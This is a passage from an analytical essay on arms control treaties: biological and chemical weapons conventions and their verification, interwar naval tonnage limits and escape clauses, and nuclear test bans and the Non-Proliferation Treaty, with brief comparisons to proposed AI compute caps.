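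A state that suspects a violation can also complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States supported biological weapons work in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an inquiry. Most governments thought the allegation baseless, but the case showed that the Convention has no independent inspectors who could prove a genuine complaint or clear a state that is falsely accused.

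### The verification talks that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add the inspections it lacked. A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a legally binding protocol from 1995. The draft would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited them and investigated suspected violations. By early 2001 governments still disagreed about export controls and the extent of the visits.

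On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it. American officials argued that inspections would expose military and commercial secrets without catching a determined violator. The technical part of this objection is serious, because a weapons programme can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample in ordinary fermenters, then clean the equipment before an inspector arrives. An inspection that found no violation could then give other governments false confidence.

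The Soviet programme, however, was large. American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, although their hosts denied everything. The visits did not prove a violation, but they strengthened suspicions and gave the two governments specific questions to press. Regular visits under a protocol might have done the same years earlier, though they would have been less useful against a small laboratory with a few trained staff.

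The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) notes that several delegations wanted to continue in 2001 and could have done so without the consensus rule. Many of the countries most worried about inspections had large biotechnology industries, so a protocol without the United States would have covered less than its supporters wanted. But it would have created an inspectorate that other states could join later.

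That leaves a system of annual reports on laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The parties agreed to exchange this information, but nobody verifies it, and many states send nothing. By December 2025, a record 117 of the 189 parties had submitted reports for the year.

### Chemical inspections, Syria and Ukraine

The chemical convention created the OPCW, an organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors and laboratories. States declare their weapons and the industrial plants that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors check these declarations, and they continuously monitored the work at plants that destroyed weapons. Any party may request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. No government made such a request in the Convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.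 The treaty has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced its hardest test in Syria, which joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. Under an accelerated plan, Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and foreign ships and factories finished destroying them in January 2016. The military threat brought Syria into the treaty, but the deal that averted the strikes would have been much harder to carry out during a civil war without an existing inspectorate and an agreed method of destruction.

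The Syrian government nevertheless kept part of its capability. A joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW concluded that its forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Chlorine has so many civilian uses that states do not have to declare it, though using it as a weapon violates the Convention. Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry in November 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and its investigators attributed several more attacks to the Syrian air force. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, though the attacks had largely stopped by then. Both decisions were possible because the OPCW can act by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors to look for weapons that his government had concealed.

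Ukraine accuses Russian forces of thousands of chemical attacks since the 2022 invasion, most of them with tear gas dropped into trenches. The Protocol's parties had disagreed for decades over whether it banned tear gas. The chemical convention settled the question by letting police use it but prohibiting it as a method of warfare. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a common tear gas. It did not identify who was responsible, which Ukraine had not asked it to do. The United States concluded in May 2024 that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence services reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of the same. The laboratory evidence for tear gas on the battlefield is therefore strong, but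 the attribution to Russia rests mainly on statements by Ukraine and allied governments.

Russia's record also shows the limits of declarations. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, attackers in England used the nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy. Britain held Russia responsible, which Russia denies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain imposed sanctions in July 2026 on seven scientists and two laboratories over this attack and the fatal poisoning of Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader. Inspectors can verify the destruction of thousands of tonnes, but a few grams in an undeclared laboratory are much harder to find. The OPCW's members responded to the 2018 attack the following year by adding Novichok agents to the list of chemicals that states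 must declare, which did not require a new treaty.

### The biological working group since December 2025

Since 2023 a working group of the biological convention's parties has been trying to restore some of what was lost in 2001. Its mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), includes compliance and verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries, and it allows for legally binding measures. The group works by consensus, and the parties urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

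It missed that date. When the session of 8–12 December 2025 ended, delegates had read only to page 21 of the 29-page draft report and had agreed on about half of it. CBW Events reports that Russia spoke more often than any other delegation and that Iran repeatedly reopened positions no one else supported. The parties' annual meeting closed on 15 December, the day it opened, because Russia objected to the rules on observers for the third year running. At an event that day, the United States promoted President Trump's proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the Convention, though many details remained unresolved.

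In February 2026 the group raised the agreed share of the text from about 60 to 75 per cent. By the end of its August session the share was 93.5 per cent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These figures overstate how close the group is to success, because they include text that delegates have approved only informally, and no paragraph binds any government until all governments accept the whole report. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress on a new body for scientific advice but continuing disputes over controls on the transfer of biological materials and equipment.

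Governments agree that a further group should study verification after the next review conference, in 2027, but they disagree on its scope. The United States wanted it to concentrate on the duties not to acquire weapons and to destroy existing ones. Other states wanted to include the duty to share biological technology for peaceful purposes. Delegates settled most of this text in August, but they still disagree about whether verification measures must be legally binding. The current group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Even if it succeeds, the result will be more talks about inspections. In December 2025, delegates estimated that a new organisation would take at least a decade to set up, even if treaty negotiations began at once.

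Failure to agree could do harm out of proportion to the remaining disputes. In August the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had chaired the conference that created the group, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might be better, and Guthrie himself suggests the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol also has no inspectors, but it could support work on investigating alleged attacks without reopening the argument about technology transfers.

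### How much did the wording, the inspections and low military value achieve?

The two conventions have almost the same absolute wording, so it cannot explain why their records differ. It did not stop the Soviet Union from building biological weapons or Syria from using sarin. Its effect is easier to see in how governments respond when accused of violations. They deny the facts or accuse their enemies of lying, but none now claims a right to use these weapons. Ukraine could have claimed a right to respond with gas under a reservation allowing retaliation, but it has asked the OPCW for technical help instead. The wording has probably left states with fewer excuses for keeping stockpiles, a substantial improvement on the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

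Verification helped most with the destruction of chemical weapons. Large rivals gave up arsenals they had long considered necessary, and each could see that the other was doing so. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990, before the Convention existed, to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, so the inspectors did not create the political will. Inspections made that decision safer to carry out and extended it to other countries. They have been much less effective against small, hidden programmes.

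The low military value of biological weapons mattered most at the beginning. It helps explain why the United States abandoned them without a treaty and why governments accepted a ban they could not verify. CBW Events credits the biological convention with a major part in preventing these weapons from spreading widely over the past fifty years. That may be right, but the Convention's effect is hard to separate from lack of interest, because many of the states that did not pursue biological weapons had little reason to.

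Governments can also judge military value differently. Soviet planners wanted biological weapons for long-range strategic attacks and pursued them at great expense, while American planners thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. Such judgements may also change. At the August session, the working group's chair cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. If such work eventually makes biological weapons more predictable or easier to aim, their military drawbacks will protect the ban less than they did in 1972, and the ban still has no inspectors to make up for the loss.

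## Naval arms limits between the wars: numerical caps with clauses for war and rearmament

The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 let the great powers keep every kind of warship, unlike the biological and chemical conventions, which prohibit whole classes of weapon. The naval treaties limited how large ships could be and, for some kinds, how many tons each navy could have. The compute caps that Finke examines would similarly restrict AI training by scale. The treaties also had clauses on what a party could do if it went to war or if another state built too much, and governments used several of these clauses between 1936 and 1939.

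### The Washington treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships that they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American government opened a conference in Washington, which also drafted the failed treaty on gas and submarines. On 6 February 1922 the three countries, with France and Italy, signed a naval treaty. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, sets total tonnages for aircraft carriers and for capital ships, which were mainly battleships and battlecruisers. It defines a new capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or has guns larger than 8 inches.

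| Power | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ceilings for capital ships gave the United States, Britain and Japan a ratio of 5:5:3, with France and Italy at about 1.7 each. The ceilings applied to replacement, so a navy could start above its ceiling, as Britain's did, and shrink to it as it scrapped old ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or have guns larger than 16 inches. The powers also agreed to start no new capital ships until 12 November 1931, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian replacements. In London in 1930 they extended this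 pause by five years. Pathe Super Gazette's newsreel *5 Powers Sign Naval Treaty* (1930) called it a building "holiday".

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But the ratio remained unpopular in the Japanese navy.

The treaty had no inspectors. Each power had to tell the others which capital ships and carriers it was replacing, the dimensions and displacement of each new ship, and when work on it began and ended. A government could hardly hide a battleship, which took years to build in a large shipyard, but foreign observers could not easily tell how much it weighed.

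A party at war could suspend nearly all its obligations until the fighting ended, if it notified the others that the emergency required this. If the others could not then agree on changes to the treaty among themselves, any of them could suspend its obligations too. Even in war, no party could turn ships marked for scrapping back into warships or seize warships that its yards were building for another country. In peacetime, a party that felt threatened by changed circumstances could call a conference but had no right to exceed its limits.

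The treaty was to last until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. One party's notice would end it for all five. By contrast, when a state withdraws from the chemical or biological weapons convention, the convention stays in force for the other parties.

### Competition in uncapped ships

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. Navies soon treated the maximum size as the normal one and built many cruisers. According to the publisher's page for Jordan's *Warships After London*, the treaty's ten-year ban on new battleships "threw greater emphasis on large cruisers". A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. The London treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan.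 France and Italy refused to join that part.

The original cap became a staged commitment as later negotiators extended it to more types of ship. Designers kept finding types of ship it did not cover. Japan planned a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the Ryujo, because the Washington treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons. The 1930 treaty closed that gap by counting carriers of any size. *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, also bars carriers of 10,000 tons or less from having guns larger than 6.1 inches. It left surface warships of 600 tons or less unlimited, so Japan built torpedo boats just under that size and loaded them with heavy weapons. In March 1934 one of them, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm and about 100 of her crew died. Japan also expanded its naval air force, which the treaties did not limit. The programme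 it approved after the London conference included plans for 14 new air groups.

Some of this substitution was deliberate. The Washington treaty let each power make two large carriers out of capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States converted the Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan the Akagi and Kaga, both of which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Naval aviation would have existed without the limits on battleships, but navies might not have paid for carriers this large.

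Substituting other weapons for battleships weakened the caps but did not make them pointless. A cruiser cost far less than a battleship and could not fight one on equal terms, so the powers still saved money by avoiding the most expensive form of competition. The gain was smaller for governments that feared submarines or aircraft more than battleships.

### The escape clauses of 1930 and 1936

In the 1930 London treaty, three powers accepted limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not. Britain in particular worried that their building would leave its capped fleet too small for the Mediterranean. Article 21 therefore let a party increase its tonnage if building by a power outside the limits materially affected that party's security. The party had to tell the others how much it would add, in which type of ship and why, but did not need their permission. The others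 could then increase their own tonnage proportionately. Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

By then the Washington treaty was ending. Japan had demanded a common ceiling for all the major navies, and when the United States and Britain refused, it gave notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1934. Delegates met in London to negotiate a replacement, but Japan left the conference on 15 January 1936, as Papers Past's *Naval Treaty* records. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March.

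The new treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships, but not total tonnage. It required each party to announce its building programme every year and to send details of each ship at least four months before starting it. It also tried to stop navies from building ships between a cruiser and a battleship in size, by forbidding them to start most capital ships under 17,500 tons or cruisers over 8,000 tons before 1943. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains three general escape clauses, and lets each party judge whether its security requires it to use them.

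| Article | What had to happen | What a party could then do | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | The party was at war, and this materially affected its naval needs | Suspend any or all of its obligations | None, but prompt notice |
| 25 | A non-party authorised, built or acquired a battleship, carrier or submarine beyond the treaty's limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns for the rest of the treaty | Three months of consultation |
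| 26 | Any other change of circumstances materially affected the party's security | Depart from its announced building programme for the current year | Three months of consultation |

A separate clause let a party build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons if another power's cruiser building threatened it. Under Article 26, a party could not treat another party's lawful shipbuilding as a change of circumstances that justified escalation.

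Once one party had given notice under Article 25 and three months had passed, all the parties could exceed the old limits until the treaty expired at the end of 1942, subject to any agreement they reached in the meantime. The article had no provision for restoring the limits if the threat passed. Article 24, on war, did require the parties to consult after the fighting about when to resume their obligations.

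### From 14 inches to 45,000 tons

Britain wanted smaller and cheaper battleships, and the 1936 treaty lowered the maximum gun calibre from 16 inches to 14. But the lower limit would hold only if all five Washington powers agreed to it by the time the treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Otherwise, the maximum would return to 16 inches.

In January 1937 Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that Japan was the only major naval power that had not accepted the 14-inch limit on guns. Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted it, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Britain planned to ask Japan to avoid any action that would make other powers use the escalator clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Another of Hull's telegrams, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in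 Switzerland (Wilson)* (1937), records Japan's objection to limiting the type of ship without limiting total quantity.

Japan formally declined on 27 March. In a British parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1937), one member told the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that the treaty's value was now "practically nil". Eden disagreed. The limit returned to 16 inches as the treaty provided, without anyone using an escape clause. The United States asked Japan again in June, because it had to choose guns for its next battleships, and the Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported that Japan would again refuse. The Americans then chose 16-inch guns. Britain, which had promoted the lower limit, had already committed itself to 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them.

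The limit on displacement lasted a year longer. Western governments had received reports that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, but Japan was outside the treaty and no longer gave them any information. On 5 February 1938, Britain, the United States and France asked Japan for assurances about its plans. Japan refused a week later, Eden told Parliament (Hansard, 1938).

Article 25 required an actual ship that exceeded the limits, and the three governments could not prove that one existed. Johnson, an American diplomat in London, reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that France had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. On 8 March 1938, Hull conceded in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence". He preferred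 Article 26, which did not require an oversized ship. But that article mentions only annual building programmes, so a government would have had to read it very broadly to justify exceeding the size limit.

The Americans eventually agreed to use Article 25 and to base the case on Japan's silence. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed saying that Japan's refusal left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports. He also warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

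The governments published their notices on 1 April and began the three months of consultation. Hull had wanted no upper limit, while Britain wanted a low one. On 30 June they signed a protocol raising the maximum from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and leaving gun calibre at 16 inches. Hansard (1938) records the British navy minister, Duff Cooper, telling Parliament that this was "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached" and that Britain would stay below 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a matching protocol with Britain the same day. The Soviet Union followed in July, according to Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938), and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) lists Italy's accession in December.

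The outbreak of war ended the limits within weeks. Britain suspended all its obligations on 3 September 1939, France on 10 September and Canada on 11 September. The United States was neutral, but Article 24 also allowed a party to suspend once others had done so and consultation had produced no agreement. It gave notice on 2 October in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* (Hull, 1939), citing the other suspensions. The treaty expired during the war, so the parties never held the consultation about resuming it.

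### False displacement figures

Several governments also exceeded the limits without invoking any of the treaties' clauses. Italy declared its Littorio-class battleships at 35,000 tons, but they displaced more than 40,000. It began the first two in 1934, when the Washington treaty still bound it. Germany declared the same figure for the Bismarck, which was about 6,000 tons heavier. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons but built them well above that. It also designed them so that it could replace their fifteen 6.1-inch guns with ten 8-inch guns, and did so from 1939, after leaving the treaties. Other navies could not have proved from the declared tonnage that Japan was preparing to exceed the limits in this way.

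The United States took a more legalistic approach with the Lexington and Saratoga. It listed them at the permitted 33,000 tons, although they displaced about 36,000. To justify the difference, it relied on a clause written for rebuilding existing ships, which allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack.

Other governments had few ways to catch understated tonnage. In August 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia entered the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion, and staff there found that she was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Britain did little about the violation, probably because it did not want to drive Italy away from naval limits altogether. The treaty had no procedure for challenging a declared tonnage, so a government that suspected cheating had to either start a diplomatic quarrel or stay silent.

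### Orderly adjustment or a collapse already under way

The escape clauses arguably worked in 1938. The three governments gave notice, explained their reasons and waited three months, as the treaty required. The United States accepted a ceiling it had not wanted, although its designers had begun that year with sketches of about 49,000 tons, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Other European powers accepted the same ceiling. France went further, saying it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that figure, according to *Navy Strength* on Papers Past. Without Article 25, the United States might have left the treaty, and Britain and France would have lost both the limits and advance notice of American building.

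The argument that the clauses only recorded a collapse rests first on Japan, which had started the battleship Yamato in November 1937, at about 64,000 tons and with 18.1-inch guns. British and American officials suspected a ship of at least 43,000 tons, which was over the old limit but far below her actual size. The new ceiling was almost 20,000 tons too low to match her. Japanese naval circles said in April 1938 that American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships, but the Yamato had already been under construction for five months. Germany accepted the new ceiling, yet in July 1939 it began a battleship designed at more than 50,000 tons.

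The escape clauses kept order among governments that still wanted limits but did nothing to restrain the states that had caused the trouble. They did not cause the collapse, because Japan had decided to leave in 1934, over the ratio, before anyone had drafted Article 25. Without escape clauses, the parties to the 1936 treaty would still have faced a Japanese navy free of limits, and they would probably have abandoned the treaty sooner.

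The clauses would have worked better if the parties could have found out what Japan was building. Article 25 required evidence about a state that had no duty to inform them, so the most secretive rival was the hardest to respond to lawfully. The governments therefore treated secrecy as evidence, an inference that was reasonable in this case and turned out to be correct. But the same reasoning would have let them escalate against a state that was only hiding a weak fleet.

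The Washington treaty did better, although it gave its parties no peacetime right to exceed their limits. Its ceilings and the building pause prevented a battleship race for about fourteen years, although Italy violated the treaty near the end. Tight budgets in the 1920s, the Depression, and the participation of all five major navies helped. The treaty was also fragile, because notice of termination from Japan alone released every party, including governments that would have preferred to continue.

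## Nuclear weapons: partial test bans, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2017 prohibition

States have tried both approaches on nuclear weapons. Between 1958 and 1996 they restricted test explosions in stages, ending with a treaty text that bans all such explosions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate about giving them up. A 2017 treaty prohibits the weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

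A test ban restricts new designs more than existing arsenals. A government can build a simple bomb without testing it, but will hesitate to rely on a compact or much more powerful design that it has never tested. An explosion's strength, or yield, is usually given in kilotons. One kiloton is equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

| Step | What it forbade | What remained allowed | Time until the next step |
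|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958–61 | All tests by three states, through separate promises | Preparing to test again | Two years after it collapsed |
| Treaty of 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests of any size | 11 years |
| Treaty of 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller underground tests | 22 years |
| Treaty of 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction | Not yet in force |

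### The moratorium and the ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958, soon after opening talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Fallout from their tests had alarmed the public in many countries. Each government announced its own halt, conditional on the others' restraint, without signing an agreement. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

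At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history, at some 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to organise, so Soviet scientists had almost certainly begun work while their diplomats were still negotiating. The moratorium did not forbid preparations or give anyone the right to look for them. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

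Meanwhile the Geneva talks had stalled over detection. In 1958 experts from both sides had agreed that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could identify most underground explosions above five kilotons. New American data then suggested that many small explosions would look like earthquakes. American scientists also worked out that a test could be hidden by exploding the bomb inside a large underground cavity, a method now called decoupling. The gas presses on the cavity walls without crushing much rock, so the seismic signal is far weaker. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as spying. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered no more than three.

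In July 1963 the three governments set underground tests aside and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The treaty has no inspectors, because states could already detect explosions in those places from a distance.

The negotiators divided the tests this way because of detection, but detection was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. Weapons laboratories and armed forces in both countries wanted to continue testing, so the argument over inspections suited them. When the US Senate considered the treaty, the American military chiefs insisted on staying ready to resume atmospheric tests because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961.

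The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties. France and China did not join, and they continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did little to slow weapons development, because testing moved underground. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 2017, of which just over 500 were in the atmosphere and most of the rest were underground. In the preamble, the parties promised to continue negotiations to end all tests "for all time", but the treaty had removed the fallout that made voters care about testing. This public health success probably made a complete ban less urgent.

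### The 150-kiloton threshold of 1974

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was to apply only from 31 March 1976, and both countries tested larger weapons in the meantime.

Both governments wanted to keep testing most of the warheads they were developing, so they set the threshold at 150 kilotons, even though seismologists could detect far smaller explosions. The treaty also created a new measurement problem. Under the 1963 treaty, a state only had to establish that a forbidden explosion had happened. Now it also had to judge whether a lawful kind of explosion had been too large, and a seismic signal depends on the local rock as well as the yield. Hard rock at the main Soviet site carried the waves more efficiently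 than the ground in Nevada, so American analysts who relied on Nevada data could mistake a lawful Soviet test for a violation.

Under the treaty, the two governments would exchange geological data to improve these estimates, but only after ratifying it. American sceptics wanted better estimates before ratification. In a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon describes the treaty as still in "Senate limbo" under President Reagan, with arguments over Soviet cheating unresolved. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and a 1990 protocol added on-site measurement and inspection. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed, though both sides had said in 1976 that they would respect the threshold.

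Like its predecessor, the 1974 treaty committed the parties to negotiate an end to all tests. Talks between 1977 and 1980 failed, and the next step came only after the Cold War. The Soviet Union last tested a weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992. By then both governments had less need for new warheads, which probably did more to stop their testing than the duty to negotiate did.

### The comprehensive ban and its 44 necessary states

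The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Article I, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" and sets no threshold. In a statement published by the CTBTO (2019), the organisation preparing the treaty's verification system, a group of senior advisers said that all signatories understand this article to mean "zero-yield". Signatories may still use chemical explosives to compress plutonium, provided that no self-sustaining chain reaction begins.

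The treaty has much stronger verification than its predecessors. By February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned monitoring facilities were operating (CTBTO, 2026). They detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, and very low-pitched sound and radioactive particles in the air. They can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections of smaller or disputed events, but only after it enters into force.

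The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states in its Annex 2 ratify it. These states took part in the negotiations and, as Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* explains, had nuclear research or power reactors at the time. This criterion allowed the negotiators to include India, Pakistan and Israel without calling them nuclear-armed states. Several governments, including Russia and China, did not want to give up testing while these three remained free to test. India objected to a rule that made the treaty's entry into force depend on its consent, and refused to sign.

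In all, 179 states have ratified, most recently Tonga, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 have not:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but never ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, or that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia cited the American failure to ratify when it revoked its own ratification during the war in Ukraine. Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026) quotes the Russian foreign ministry as saying that the revocation restored the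 balance with the United States. The ministry added that Russia remains committed to the treaty and to its own testing moratorium, but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested. The treaty was not in force anyway, so the main practical effect of the revocation was to raise the number of states whose ratification was still needed from eight to nine.

The 44-state rule protects a government from having to give up tests while a rival remains free to test. But it also lets any of the 44 keep the whole treaty out of force, much as France's refusal to ratify stopped the gas ban of 1922. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications from any states and entered into force four years after it opened for signature. A similar rule would probably have brought the test ban into force by 2000, with inspections available for its members, but without some of the states most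 likely to test.

Even so, only North Korea has conducted declared nuclear tests since India and Pakistan tested in May 1998. A signatory's interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose ends if it makes clear that it will not join. The Trump administration has come close to doing so by declaring that it will not ask the Senate to approve the treaty (Kimball 2025), but the United States has not withdrawn its signature.

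### American statements on testing since October 2025

In late October 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* notes that Russia had just tested two new delivery systems, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik missile and the Poseidon torpedo. Neither test involved a nuclear explosion. Trump could have meant full-scale explosions, very small ones or experiments without a chain reaction.

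Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave Trump's phrase the mildest reading. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42* reports that he said in an interview days later that the tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon. In a speech on 6 February 2026, included in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno instead said the phrase referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. He accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its tests.

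The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February it added that its instruments had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and both far below the 500-tonne level, but that the data were not enough to establish their cause. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, told a conference the following week that measurements in Kazakhstan indicated a magnitude of 2.75 and a "probable explosion", according to SpaceWar. China called the allegations "outright lies".

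The public evidence does not settle the dispute. DiNanno referred to Chinese preparations for tests in the hundreds of tonnes, and an explosion of that size in solid rock would normally have produced a much stronger signal. The American account therefore depends on decoupling, which is technically possible but leaves outsiders with little to check. An on-site inspection might have found radioactive traces, but none is available because the treaty is not in force. The United States and China are both among the nine states whose ratification it still needs.

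Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, explains the order as a response to these alleged tests. If so, the order resembles the battleship escalation of 1938, which also rested on suspicion of a secretive rival. But the naval treaty required consultation before escalation. The testing moratorium has no such procedure and is still, as in 1958, a set of separate national promises.

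Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that by late October 2026 the United States had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive nuclear tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, announced that it had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). According to the Turkish report, scientists had prepared a large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a decoupled nuclear test.

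### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: 25 years, then indefinitely

The NPT, which entered into force in 1970, divides its parties into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested before 1967, may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other parties promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, non-nuclear states keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline for either.

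Italy and West Germany, among others, were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons permanently before they had seen how the bargain worked. The negotiators therefore gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, because they could threaten a short extension if the nuclear powers did too little.

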